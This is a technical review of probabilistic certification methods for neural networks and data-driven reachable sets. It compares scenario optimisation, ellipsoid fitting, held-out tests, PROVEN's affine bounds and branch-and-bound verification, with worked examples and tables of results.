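Replacing P by a symmetric positive definite matrix L, with the set's points written as y = c + Lz for ‖z‖ ≤ 1, makes r̂ = aᵀc + b − ‖La‖ concave, but in two or more dimensions the sampled constraints are not convex. For example, let L₁ have the rows (19, 9) and (9, 6), and let L₂ have the rows (21, 11) and (11, 14). Both ellipses around the origin contain the point y = (20.2, 10.1), since L₁⁻¹y and L₂⁻¹y have lengths of about 0.97 and 0.99. For the average of the two matrices the length is 1.01, so the point lies just outside that ellipse.

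Some freedom of shape is compatible with the theorem. If the centre is fixed and the axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, the unknowns are the n half-axis lengths lᵢ. The sampled constraint

Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)²/lᵢ² ≤ 1

is convex in these lengths, and the map is concave. A user who needs slanted ellipsoids can fit the smallest one first and compute r̂ afterwards. The bound remains valid, although another ellipsoid in the family might have certified more.

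A more flexible family of sets also needs more samples. For ten outputs, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001, the simple condition gives 901 samples for a ball, 1,261 for a box and 3,061 for the smallest ellipsoid.

### Joint convexity is not enough

Checking directly that a map is concave can be awkward, but checking that each hᵢ(y, θ) is jointly convex in y and θ is not a substitute, because joint convexity alone does not make r̂ affine or even concave. In a remark after Theorem 1, Anderson and Sojoudi note that joint convexity makes h an affine map and r̂ an affine function. This is true in the theorem's setting because h is already assumed to be concave, and joint convexity makes it convex as well.

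Consider a single output y, a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, and the map

h(θ) = {y : y² + θ² ≤ 1}.

The function y² + θ² − 1 is jointly convex. At θ = −1 and at θ = 1, the set contains only the point 0, so the average of the two sets is also just that point. At the average parameter θ = 0, however, the set is the whole interval [−1, 1]. The map is convex but not concave. With a = 1 and b = 0,

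r̂(θ) = −√(1 − θ²),

which is a convex function with its lowest value in the middle.

Joint convexity gives only one of the two inclusions. If hᵢ(y₁, θ₁) ≤ 0 and hᵢ(y₂, θ₂) ≤ 0, a jointly convex hᵢ is at most 0 at the average of the two pairs. The averaged output therefore lies in the set at the averaged parameter, which makes the map convex. To prove Theorem 1, Anderson and Sojoudi cite a 1986 paper by Anthony Fiacco and Jerzy Kyparisis on how the optimal value of a problem changes with its parameters. Fiacco and Kyparisis's *Computable Optimal Value Bounds for Generalized Convex Programs* summarises the relevant rules. A jointly convex minimisation problem has a convex optimal value. For a concave optimal value, the objective must be concave in the parameter, and the feasible set must either stay fixed or vary as a concave map. Liu and Li (2010) prove a generalisation of the first rule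 in *E-Convexity of the Optimal Value Function in Parametric Nonlinear Programming*. Since r̂ is the value of a minimisation, joint convexity makes it convex, but the scenario problem requires it to be concave.

Joint convexity alone is not enough to make r̂ concave, so a user who checks only that could easily go wrong. The function (y − c)ᵀP⁻¹(y − c) − 1 is jointly convex in y, c and P, but the r̂ of these ellipsoids contains −√(aᵀPa) and is not concave. Jointly linear constraints are not enough either, as the polytope with a redundant side shows.

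Local search can then miss a certificate. In the example above, suppose that b = 0.5, θ is restricted to [−0.5, 1], and the largest sampled |yⱼ| is 0.3. The sampled constraints allow θ up to about 0.95, where r̂ = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is enough for a certificate. But r̂ also rises towards the left end of the range, where it is only 0.5 − √0.75, or about −0.37. A search that starts at θ = −0.1 moves left, stops at θ = −0.5 and finds no certificate.

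### Shapes estimated from the same samples

If the shape of an ellipsoid is fixed and only its centre and size vary, it is a ball in a suitable norm and passes every test. The user still has to get the shape from somewhere. In the first version of their paper, Anderson and Sojoudi took it from the data. They drew 291 noisy inputs to a small ReLU network with two outputs, computed the covariance matrix Σ of the sampled outputs, and measured distances with the norm

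‖y‖_Q = √(yᵀQy), where Q = Σ⁻¹.

The balls of this norm are ellipses stretched in the directions where the outputs vary most. The paper then fits the centre and radius to the same 291 outputs and applies its theorems with p = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001.

Once Σ is known, the optimisation problem is convex and no harder to solve than before, but the guarantee fails. In the standard form of a scenario problem, which *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) sets out for its own estimates, each uncertain value contributes one constraint of its own. Here the constraint for sample j is ‖yⱼ − c‖_Q ≤ ρ, where Q depends on all 291 samples, so removing any one changes every constraint. The solution therefore depends on all the samples instead of at most three, and the counting argument behind the scenario theorem no longer applies.

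The safety claim in that experiment still holds. The largest reported r̂ was about 42.7, and every ellipse contained all the samples, so r̂ was no higher than the smallest sampled safety level. For ε = 0.1, the one-variable argument requires only 110 samples. But the theorem does not support the claim that the ellipses contain at least 90% of future outputs.

VC theory gives a weaker version of that claim, because it covers every ellipse that contains the samples, however the user chose it. An ellipse limits a weighted sum of y₁², y₁y₂, y₂², y₁ and y₂, so it corresponds to a half-space in five dimensions. The VC dimension of ellipses is therefore at most 6. With the bound from the section on sampling, 291 samples support a risk level of about 43% instead of 10%. Reaching 10% would take about 1,555 samples. The true coverage was probably much better than 57%, because a covariance matrix in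 two dimensions has only three free numbers, which limits how closely the shape can fit accidents of the sample.

A separate sample restores the full guarantee. The user draws a first batch of outputs, computes Q from it, and fits the centre and radius to a second, independent batch. Given the first batch, Q is a constant, so the scenario theorem applies with p = 3. Since the guarantee holds for every possible first batch, it holds overall. A poor estimate of the shape makes the ellipse larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

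In this case, the repair would have needed no extra samples. The exact formula requires only 159 samples for p = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, which leaves 132 of the original 291 for estimating the shape. The user could also fix the centre with the first batch. The radius is then the only variable, and 110 samples in the second batch are enough. This is a form of conformal prediction, with the distance from the centre as the score. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) shows that scenario optimisation with discarded samples and conformal prediction give identical set estimates.

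If the second batch only tests a finished set, we can use the first batch to choose everything about that set, and its shape can violate all the conditions of Theorem 1. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*. They built sets from two or three bell-shaped functions, where a point belongs to the set if the functions add up to at least 0.25. Fitting the widths of the functions is a nonconvex problem. They compared the held-out test with a bound that counts support constraints, using 3,000 samples in total and δ = 10⁻⁹. The table shows their best split for each system.

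| System | Fit / test samples | Risk bound, held-out test | Risk bound, support constraints | Time, held-out test | Time, support constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator, 2 states | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 10–15 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor, 6 states | 1,000 / 2,000 | 1.9% | 5.1% | 35–50 seconds | 5.5 hours |

The slower method has to solve the fitting problem again after removing each sample. Both methods produced estimated sets of about the same size, so the better bounds did not come from larger sets. Dietrich and colleagues tried nine splits for each system, and picking the best one afterwards raises δ to at most 9 × 10⁻⁹ by the union bound. Very uneven splits gave poor risk bounds. For the oscillator, using 10 samples for fitting and 2,990 for testing gave a bound of 77.6%, because the fitted set was too small. Using 2,990 for fitting and 10 for testing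 gave 87.4%, because ten tests are too few to establish a low failure rate at such high confidence.

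## Certifying and locating outputs together

In the previous section's problem, the lowest safety level r̂ of a single disc certifies the network, and the disc's position shows where the outputs lie. The weight λ sets the balance between these two goals, and Anderson and Sojoudi show its effect on a neural network that controls a system of ten connected nodes.

### A controller that loses links

Each node has one state variable and one control input, and the ten states develop over 20 steps according to

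x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

A graph neural network computes the control inputs u(t). A matrix S records the graph's links. The network mixes each node's state with the states of nodes up to two links away, applies a ReLU, and mixes the results in the same way again.

The controller loses each link with probability 0.2, and a lost link stays lost for all 20 steps. The random input is therefore the damaged matrix S′, and the map to be certified is

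f(S′) = (x₁(20), x₂(20)),

the final states of the first two nodes from one fixed starting state. Evaluating f once means simulating the whole system. The output is safe if x₁(20) is at least −0.05. As in the earlier sample-size example, ε is 0.05, δ is 0.00001 and N is 581. For a disc with centre (c₁, c₂) and radius ρ, the problem is to maximise

c₁ + 0.05 − ρ − λρ²

over all discs that contain the 581 sampled outputs.

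| λ | r̂ | Lowest x₁ in the disc | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0058 | −0.0442 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.0054 | −0.0446 | Yes |
| 100 | −0.0061 | −0.0561 | No |

At λ = 0 there is no penalty on the disc's size, and the disc is far larger than the cloud of outputs. At λ = 1 the certified level is 0.0004 lower, but the disc is much tighter. At λ = 100 the disc is tighter still, but it crosses the limit at −0.05. All 581 sampled outputs are nevertheless safe, because they lie in the first disc, which has no point below 0.0058.

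A small disc goes too low because its edge is strongly curved. To reach outputs that are far apart horizontally, it has to bulge below the lowest of them. A larger disc has a flatter edge, so it bulges less.

No value of λ suits every network. In a second example, a small tanh network with two outputs, Anderson and Sojoudi obtained levels of 0.423, 0.419 and −1.107 for λ = 0, 0.001 and 1. So λ = 1, which did almost no harm in the first example, ruins the certificate here. One reason is that r̂ has the units of the output while ρ² has those units squared, so if all outputs are multiplied by 10, λ must be divided by 10 to get the same disc. Penalising ρ instead of ρ² would remove this dependence. A user can also try several weights on the same samples, but guaranteeing that all the resulting discs are ε-covers then requires the union bound, which raises δ to 3δ for three weights.

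### Two limits on the same state

Anderson and Sojoudi then add an upper limit, so that x₁(20) must lie between −0.05 and 0. A single disc inside this strip has a radius of at most 0.025, which is too small if x₂ varies more widely than that, so they fit one disc for each limit and intersect the two. Each disc gets half of ε and half of δ, which requires 1,217 samples per disc. The intersection is then an ε-cover with confidence 1 − δ. Some samples may fall outside the intersection, because each disc only has to contain its own batch.

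The discs for λ = 0 and λ = 1 certify both limits, and those for λ = 100 certify neither. The intersection at λ = 100 also locates the outputs less tightly, in a sense, than the one at λ = 1. To see how this can happen, suppose the outputs fill the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the two discs have their centres at a height c above and below it. Each disc needs a radius of √(1 + c²) to contain the segment. At c = 0 both are the smallest such disc, and their intersection has an area of 3.14. At c = 0.75 each disc has a larger radius, 1.25, but their intersection is a lens with an area of 1.40.

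The total number of samples grows slightly faster than the square of the number of limits, so Anderson and Sojoudi suggest replacing a complicated safe set with a simpler one inside it. It is also possible to use fewer samples without changing the safe set. The exact formula requires 686 samples per disc instead of 1,217, and both discs can share the same samples, as rival classes can. If only the certificate is needed, 225 samples of the smaller of the two safety levels are enough.

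### Fitting only the smallest set

Engineers who estimate reachable sets usually care about location alone. A reachable set contains every state a system can be in at a given time, over all allowed starting states, inputs and disturbances. No algorithm can compute such sets exactly in general. *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization* (Devonport and Arcak, 2020) proposes enclosing simulated final states z₁, …, z_N in the smallest ball of a chosen norm, which may be stretched and tilted. With the Euclidean norm, this is the smallest-ellipsoid problem from the previous section. The method needs N ≥ (1.58/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p) samples. For n state variables, p is n(n + 3)/2 if the ellipsoid may tilt and 2n if its axes must be parallel to the coordinate axes. This bound does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs and disturbances.

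Devonport and Arcak tried the method on a model of a powered leg brace that helps its user stand up from a chair in 3.5 seconds. The model has six state variables and 12 parameters that depend on body weight, which varied by 5%. They fitted ellipsoids at three moments of the movement. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the method needed 1,510 simulations with free ellipsoids and 1,036 with aligned ones. The simulations took 76 and 52 minutes respectively, and fitting took less than half a minute, so the running time depended mainly on the number of simulations. When checked against 46,052 fresh simulations, the ellipsoids contained between 99.3% and 99.8% of the states. The 95% guarantee applies to each moment separately, and the union bound gives 85% for all three together.

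They also state that the guarantee holds only for convex sets. This is stricter than necessary, because the theorem requires convexity only in the unknowns. If q is a fixed function of the state, the only unknown in the sets q(z) ≤ τ is τ, and the sampled constraints q(zᵢ) ≤ τ are linear in τ whatever shape the sets have.

### A safe network that the smallest disc cannot certify

Anderson and Sojoudi answer this approach with a network of two ReLU neurons,

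f(x) = (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)).

The input is uniform on the diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), and the safety level is y₂ + 0.5. Since x₁ is never negative, the first neuron changes nothing. The second leaves the upper half of the diamond unchanged and flattens the lower half onto the line from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The outputs therefore fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their lowest safety level is 0.5, so the network is always safe. Half the outputs have exactly this level, so r̄(ε) is also 0.5 for every ε below one half.

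The triangle has a right angle at (1, 1), so its longest side is a diameter of the smallest disc containing it. That disc has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. The safety level at its lowest point, (1, −1), is −0.5, and about a fifth of the disc's area lies outside the safe set.

Moving the centre up to (1, c) requires a radius of √(1 + c²) to keep the two lower corners inside. The lowest safety level becomes

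r̂ = 0.5 − (√(1 + c²) − c).

The bracketed term shrinks as c grows, and r̂ reaches zero at c = 0.75. With the penalty λρ², the best height satisfies 1 − c/√(1 + c²) = 2λc. The table gives the solutions for the whole triangle.

| λ | Height c | Radius | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.06 | −0.22 |
| 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 2.84 | 3.01 | 0.33 |
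| Towards 0 | Unbounded | Unbounded | Approaches 0.50 |

Anderson and Sojoudi obtained a certificate with λ = 0.1, but the smallest disc failed to give one. They conclude that a good estimate of the output set may work poorly for certification.

That holds for discs, but Devonport and Arcak also allow ellipses. The smallest ellipse around the triangle has its centre at (1, 1/3) and extends 2/3 downwards, so its lowest point is at −1/3 and r̂ is 0.17. It certifies a higher level than the disc for λ = 0.1, with less than a third of the area. The smallest box certifies 0.5. But neither shape is reliable in general. The ellipse would fail if the safe set began at −0.3 instead of −0.5, and the previous section gave a box that fails although both of its samples are safe.

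### The limit on r̂

No shape or value of λ could have certified more than 0.5 here, because any set that contains all the samples also contains the one with the smallest safety level, m. A large enough Euclidean ball usually reaches this limit (see the previous section).

To find out how large it must be, let y₁ be the output with safety level m. Place the centre at a distance ρ from y₁ in the direction of a, so that the ball of radius ρ touches the plane s(y) = m at y₁. Another sample yⱼ lies in the ball if

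‖yⱼ − y₁ − ρa/‖a‖‖² ≤ ρ².

Let hⱼ = (s(yⱼ) − m)/‖a‖ be the distance of yⱼ from the plane. Expanding the square turns the condition into

‖yⱼ − y₁‖² ≤ 2ρhⱼ.

The ball therefore contains all the samples when ρ is at least the largest value of ‖yⱼ − y₁‖²/(2hⱼ), and its r̂ then equals m. The required radius is large when some output lies far to the side of y₁ but barely above it.

If two different outputs share the lowest level, no ball reaches m, because a ball touches a plane at only one point. This happens in the two-neuron example, where about half of the samples tie. The problem then has no solution at λ = 0, because larger discs get closer to 0.5 without reaching it. A disc needs a radius of about 50 to get within 0.01 of 0.5, while the triangle it encloses is 2 wide.

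For a single half-space, fitting a set never certifies a higher safety level than the smallest sampled one, and using that smallest level directly gives a lower risk level from the same samples. In the ten-node example, all 581 sampled levels are at least 0.0058. The zero-failure argument then guarantees a safety level of at least 0.0058 with a risk level of about 2% instead of 5%, for the same δ.

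The trade-off in λ arises only because one disc has to both certify safety and locate the outputs. The user can avoid it by fitting the smallest disc and, as a fourth unknown, the highest r that no sampled safety level falls below, then cutting off the part of the disc below r. The remaining set still contains every sample and certifies r = m. The problem is convex, and for four unknowns the exact formula requires 366 samples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001. The ten-node example's 581 samples would have been enough for both the tightest disc and the best certificate. In the two-neuron example, this method gives approximately the upper half of the smallest disc, which certifies 0.5.

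### Later work on reachable sets

Later methods allow more flexible sets and some failures. *Nonconvex scenario optimization for data-driven reachability* (Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak, 2024) extended the approach to nonconvex sets, and the held-out test of 2025 made them much easier to certify (see the previous section). Dietrich and colleagues also used this test for tubes, which must contain the state throughout a time interval. For a linear system with two state variables, they fitted a tube to 1,500 trajectories and tested it on 1,500 others, of which 138 left the tube. This gave a risk bound of 14.4% at δ = 10⁻⁹ and took about five minutes to compute.

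In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) certify sets of starting states instead of final ones. In their main example, a neural network proposes the states from which a controller can keep three cars from colliding. They simulate the controller from N random states in the proposed set, count k failures and get a risk bound from the same binomial formula as in the held-out test, with δ = 10⁻¹⁶. Their earlier method could certify only sets with no sampled failures. Allowing failures raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed probability of safety fell from 99.999% to 99.974%.

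They derive the same bound from conformal prediction by setting its error rate from the observed k. This step is invalid because conformal prediction requires the error rate to be fixed before sampling, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* explains. The bound is still correct for a set chosen in advance, because the held-out test allows k to be random. Using the same samples to choose the best of a thousand candidate sets raises δ to at most 10⁻¹³, which is still negligible.

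*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) combines a coarse check before use with a finer one during operation. The example is a drone that must overtake another in a race, with 12 state variables in total. The coarse check simulates pairs of nearby starting states and records the largest distance between the two trajectories at each time step. These distances define a region where the drone can rely on its learned controller. If the drone is outside this region, the finer check tests a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge. It simulates flights from random states in the ball and shrinks the ball until no simulated flight fails.

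With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, each check uses 158 samples. That is more than enough for the distance at one time step, but the coarse certificate relies on the distances at all the steps together. A 30-step simulation has 30 unknown distances, and by the exact formula 158 samples support a risk level of about 30%, not the stated 10%. Smith and colleagues leave the certification of the repeated shrinking to future work. The union bound covers it if every round uses fresh samples, but δ is then multiplied by the number of rounds. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that both guarantees apply to randomly sampled states, whereas in flight the controller influences which states occur.

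High coverage does not guarantee an accurate shape either. If a system is unsafe with probability ε when its input is uniform on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the unsafe inputs may form a smaller ball of radius ε^(1/d). With six dimensions and ε = 0.001, this radius is 0.32, so a region with a thousandth of the volume can be almost a third as wide as the whole ball. Dietrich and colleagues use this construction to show that the number of samples needed to turn a probabilistic guarantee into a certain one grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the user knows how fast the safety level can change.

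*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* proves a similar lower bound for recovering the reachable set itself. Suppose every point of the true set must lie within a distance r of the estimate, and every point of the estimate within r of the true set. For some systems with n state variables, any method based on independent samples then needs at least

(e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

samples. Here R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, T is the duration, and L limits how quickly the dynamics can drive neighbouring states apart. For six state variables, LT = 1, r = R/10 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 34 million samples, and doubling the duration raises it to about 14 billion. The ellipsoids for the leg brace, which also has six state variables, took 1,510 simulations because they only had to contain 95% of the final states.

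## Bounding the network before the probability

The certificates so far come from running the network on random inputs. PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues that needs no δ, uses the network's weights instead. It bounds the margin above and below by affine functions of the input, then calculates the probability that the lower bound is positive.

### From the weights to an affine bound

Suppose the noise changes each entry of the clean input x̄ by at most R, so that all noisy inputs lie in a box. Over this box, the value z that enters a ReLU neuron has some range. If z never changes sign, the neuron is already linear, since its output is either 0 or z. If z runs from −p to q, with p and q positive, the line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph lies on or above it:

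ReLU(z) ≤ q(z + p)/(p + q).

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph.

The margin is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. To bound it from below, the method replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line. This leaves a weighted sum over the layer before, and repeating the step back to the input gives

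g(x) ≥ ℓ(x) = vᵀx + d, for every x in the box.

Swapping the lines gives an affine upper bound, which can prove that a network fails too often. CROWN, a standard program for worst-case verification, already computes these bounds, so the probabilistic step adds almost no computation.

### From the affine bound to a probability

Because ℓ never exceeds the margin, P(g(X) ≥ r) is at least P(ℓ(X) ≥ r). If the noise averages zero, ℓ(X) has mean μ = ℓ(x̄). For independent noise entries, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of bounded random variables, gives

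P(ℓ(X) < r) ≤ exp(−(μ − r)² / (2R²‖v‖²)), for r ≤ μ.

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for r gives a lower bound on r̄(ε):

r = μ − R‖v‖√(2 ln(1/ε)).

The worst-case value of ℓ, its lowest over the whole box, is μ − R‖v‖₁, where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For 784 equal weights, ‖v‖₁ is 28 times ‖v‖, and the square root is 3.72 at ε = 0.001. Allowing a 0.1% risk therefore makes the deduction for noise about 7.5 times smaller. With 13 or fewer inputs, the worst-case value is always the better bound at this ε.

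Unlike a sampling certificate, the result covers every noise distribution with independent, zero-mean entries in the box, including all smaller noise radii. (Weng and colleagues also assume symmetric noise, which Hoeffding's inequality does not need.)

For Gaussian noise, ℓ(X) is also Gaussian, and the formula for affine networks from an earlier section gives r = μ − kσ, where σ² = vᵀΣv and k = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε). The formula allows correlated noise entries. But Gaussian noise can fall outside the box, where ℓ may exceed the margin. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation of each entry to a third of the radius, so that a single pixel stays inside 99.7% of the time. With 784 independent pixels at that limit, all of them stay inside only about 12% of the time, so the closed form alone is not a proof. The user can fix this by widening the box to about 5.3 standard deviations, which contains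 all 784 pixels with probability 99.99%, and adding the remaining 0.01% to the failure probability.

### Why the bound loosens

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate affine bounds with a small network:

a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂),
f = −2 ReLU(4a − 2b) + ReLU(2a + b).

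At the clean input (0, 1), the output is 6. The noise radius is 2, and the table adds three smaller radii. Interval arithmetic gives the ranges of the hidden neurons, and the lower line is always zero.

| Radius R | ℓ at the clean input | Lowest ℓ in the box | True lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −11.7 | −6.5 |
| 2 | −36.8 | −42 | −33 |

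At radius 0.1 no neuron changes sign, so the bound is exact. At radius 0.5, under uniform noise, the output is negative 5.6% of the time, so the network meets a risk level of 10%. PROVEN cannot certify this, because ℓ is negative at the clean input. Under symmetric noise, ℓ(X) is then negative at least half the time, so even the sharpest probability inequality for ℓ(X) gives a risk bound of at least 50%.

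At z = 0, the gap between the ReLU and its upper line is pq/(p + q), which doubles when the range of z doubles. A larger noise radius widens every range. Depth makes this worse, because each layer's ranges include the slack from earlier layers.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Anderson and Sojoudi ran PROVEN on digit classifiers at several risk levels. From two of its bounds at the same radius, we can solve the formula above for μ, the value of ℓ at the clean image. The table gives averages over ten images at ε = 0.001, with μ calculated this way.

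| Radius | PROVEN, 2 × 20 | Sampling, 2 × 20 | μ, 2 × 20 | PROVEN, 3 × 1,024 | Sampling, 3 × 1,024 | μ, 3 × 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.51 | 14.11 | 25.2 | 68.87 | 36.86 | 69.9 |
| 0.05 | −1.33 | 12.34 | 1.9 | −111.09 | 34.32 | −104 |
| 0.1 | −42.09 | 10.25 | −35.8 | −729.24 | 31.10 | −716 |
| 0.5 | −404.42 | −7.21 | −373 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 | −6,818 |

The true margin at the clean image does not depend on the radius, but its lower bound μ falls sharply as the radius grows. In the smaller network, μ drops by about 38 between radii 0.05 and 0.1, while the deduction for noise grows by only about 3. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from the affine bound.

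For the same reason, accepting more risk hardly increases the certified radius. For a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, Weng and colleagues certify a radius of 0.01288 at a risk level of 0.01% and 0.01295 at a risk level of 95%. Their gain over the worst-case radius shrinks with depth. At a risk level of 0.01%, it is 76% for two layers of 1,024 neurons, 47% for three and 34% for four. For a seven-layer network that classifies colour photographs, it is 11% at the same risk level. With an older, less flexible choice of lines, the gain for four layers is 2%.

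Marzari and colleagues tighten the bound by estimating each neuron's range from random samples, which gives narrower ranges than interval arithmetic. They report certified radii up to 3.31 times those of related probabilistic methods, including PROVEN. However, a sampled range can miss extreme values, which introduces a new source of error. Their guarantees hold with at least 99% confidence, which is much weaker than the δ = 0.00001 of the sampling certificates.

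### Comparison with the sampling certificate

In their first paper, Anderson and Sojoudi compared the largest radii that PROVEN and the smallest-sampled-margin test could certify. The table shows their results for ReLU networks at ε = 0.001, with CROWN's worst-case radii alongside. The times are for a full search over radii.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Worst case | PROVEN | Sampling | Time, PROVEN | Time, sampling |
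|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.0275 | 0.0486 | 0.350 | 0.04 s | 77 s |
| 3 × 20 | 0.0224 | 0.0381 | 0.351 | 0.09 s | 61 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0553 | 0.607 | 0.9 s | 214 s |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.0240 | 0.0353 | 0.645 | 22 s | 363 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.569 | 67 s | 535 s |

The radius from sampling is 7 times PROVEN's for the smallest network, 44 times for the deepest, and 64 times for a tanh network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. PROVEN is faster in these comparisons, but its running time barely depends on ε. At ε = 0.25, sampling is faster, taking 1.5 seconds for the search on the deepest ReLU network compared with PROVEN's 55 seconds.

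For the two networks with 20 neurons per layer, the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input averages about 0.07, which is larger than PROVEN's radii. An exact worst-case analysis of these networks therefore certifies a larger radius than PROVEN does, and with no risk instead of a 0.1% risk. Exact analysis is practical only for small networks, so PROVEN's advantage is on larger ones.

Linear classifiers are a useful check because their affine bound is exact, so any looseness comes from the probability step. With 50 inputs, ten classes and ε = 0.001, PROVEN certifies a radius of 0.224, while sampling certifies an average of 0.374. Most of this difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which must also hold for noise that always takes its extreme values. Under uniform noise with many inputs of similar weight, ℓ(X) is nearly Gaussian, and its 0.1% quantile lies about 1.78R‖v‖ below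 the mean, compared with 3.72R‖v‖ in PROVEN's formula.

The longer paper reports levels for 100 such classifiers. At radius 0.1, PROVEN gives 1.40 and sampling gives 1.56. At radius 0.5, PROVEN gives −1.06 and sampling gives −0.29. Anderson and Sojoudi conclude that the two methods succeed and fail together, but they tested no radius between these two. If the levels change linearly between them, they reach zero at a radius of about 0.33 for PROVEN and 0.44 for sampling.

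One set of figures in the longer paper is hard to explain. At radius 0.01, PROVEN's bound for the 2 × 20 network is 24.51, while the smallest sampled margin averages 14.11. Anderson and Sojoudi take this to mean that PROVEN is tighter at small radii. A valid lower bound on a quantile can exceed the smallest sample. But ℓ never exceeds the margin, so for PROVEN to give 24.51, the average margin on the clean images would have to be at least 25.2. The sampled margins must approach the clean margin as the noise shrinks, and extrapolating the sampled minima at four radii to zero noise gives only about 14.5.

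The two columns therefore cannot describe the same images, rival classes and scale. PROVEN's figure is between 1.69 and 1.87 times the sampled one on all four ReLU digit networks, which suggests a systematic cause. Since each image's rival class was random, the two methods may have been tested against different rivals. The levels in the two columns are not directly comparable at small radii. The conclusion about radii is safer, since PROVEN's radii are close to those Weng and colleagues published and the gap is far larger than a factor of two.

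### Sampling a shallower network

Anderson and Sojoudi also combine the two approaches. They keep the first k layers of the network, replace all later layers with affine bounds, and sample the resulting shallower network. Its safety level never exceeds that of the original, so the smallest sampled level is still a valid lower bound on r̄(ε), with the usual δ. Keeping more layers tightens the bound but makes each sample take longer to compute.

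Anderson and Sojoudi tested this on random ReLU networks with 10 inputs, 10 outputs, 250 neurons per hidden layer and between 3 and 25 layers. For a 25-layer network, keeping one layer cuts the multiplications per sample from about 1.44 million to 5,000. The measured sampling time fell by nearly two orders of magnitude when they kept a fixed number of layers, and by nearly one when the number kept grew with the logarithm or the square root of the depth. They describe the loss from using the shallower networks as minimal and roughly constant in depth; the average certified level of the full networks was 0.1.

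Random networks with ten inputs are an easy case, though. The affine bounds come from the same technique as PROVEN's, and PROVEN's bounds gave the trained 3 × 1,024 network a clean margin of −716 at a radius of 0.1. Keeping one or two layers may not make such a bound useful.

The saving also excludes the time to compute the affine bounds. For the 3 × 1,024 network, one PROVEN bound took 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, while 25,026 samples of the full network took 1.8 to 2.3 seconds. The shallower network is therefore worthwhile mainly at very small risk levels, where millions of samples use the same set of affine bounds.

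### Splitting on the signs of neurons

An affine bound is loose only because some neurons can change sign. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, remove this cause one neuron at a time with branch and bound, a general technique that divides a problem into smaller ones until the bounds on each are good enough. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute affine bounds for the whole input region, and from them a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a safe output.
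2. Pick a neuron that can change sign and split the region into a branch where its input is negative and one where it is not. The neuron is linear in both.
3. Recompute the affine bounds in each branch, and bound the probability that an input falls in the branch and gives a safe output.
4. Add up the bounds over all branches. Stop if the total lower bound reaches 1 − ε, which certifies the network, or if the total upper bound drops below 1 − ε, which proves that the network fails the requirement. Otherwise, split the branch with the largest gap between its bounds.

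In the small network above, only two neurons can change sign at radius 0.5. After splitting on both, f is affine in every branch, and adding up the failure probabilities of the branches gives the exact total of 5.6%. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the algorithm always reaches a correct answer for ReLU networks if it can compute the branch probabilities exactly. But the number of branches can double with every neuron, so the algorithm may take far too long.

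They tested two rules for choosing which neuron to split. One splits the earliest layers first and worked better on fully connected networks. The other estimates how much each split would improve the bound and worked better on convolutional networks. The noise was Gaussian, with 99.7% of it within a radius of 0.02 for digits and 0.01 for photographs, and ε was 0.05. The table shows how often each method reached a verdict within 120 seconds on a fast graphics card. The BaB-prob column uses the better rule for each row, and its average times include the runs that timed out. "Input splitting" is an earlier branch-and-bound method by Boetius, Leue and Sutter that divides the input region into boxes.

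| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob | Average time, BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 × 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 0.25 s |
| Digits, 10 × 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 65 s |
| Photographs, 10 × 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 7 s |
| Photographs, convolutional, 4 layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% | 85 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 64 s |

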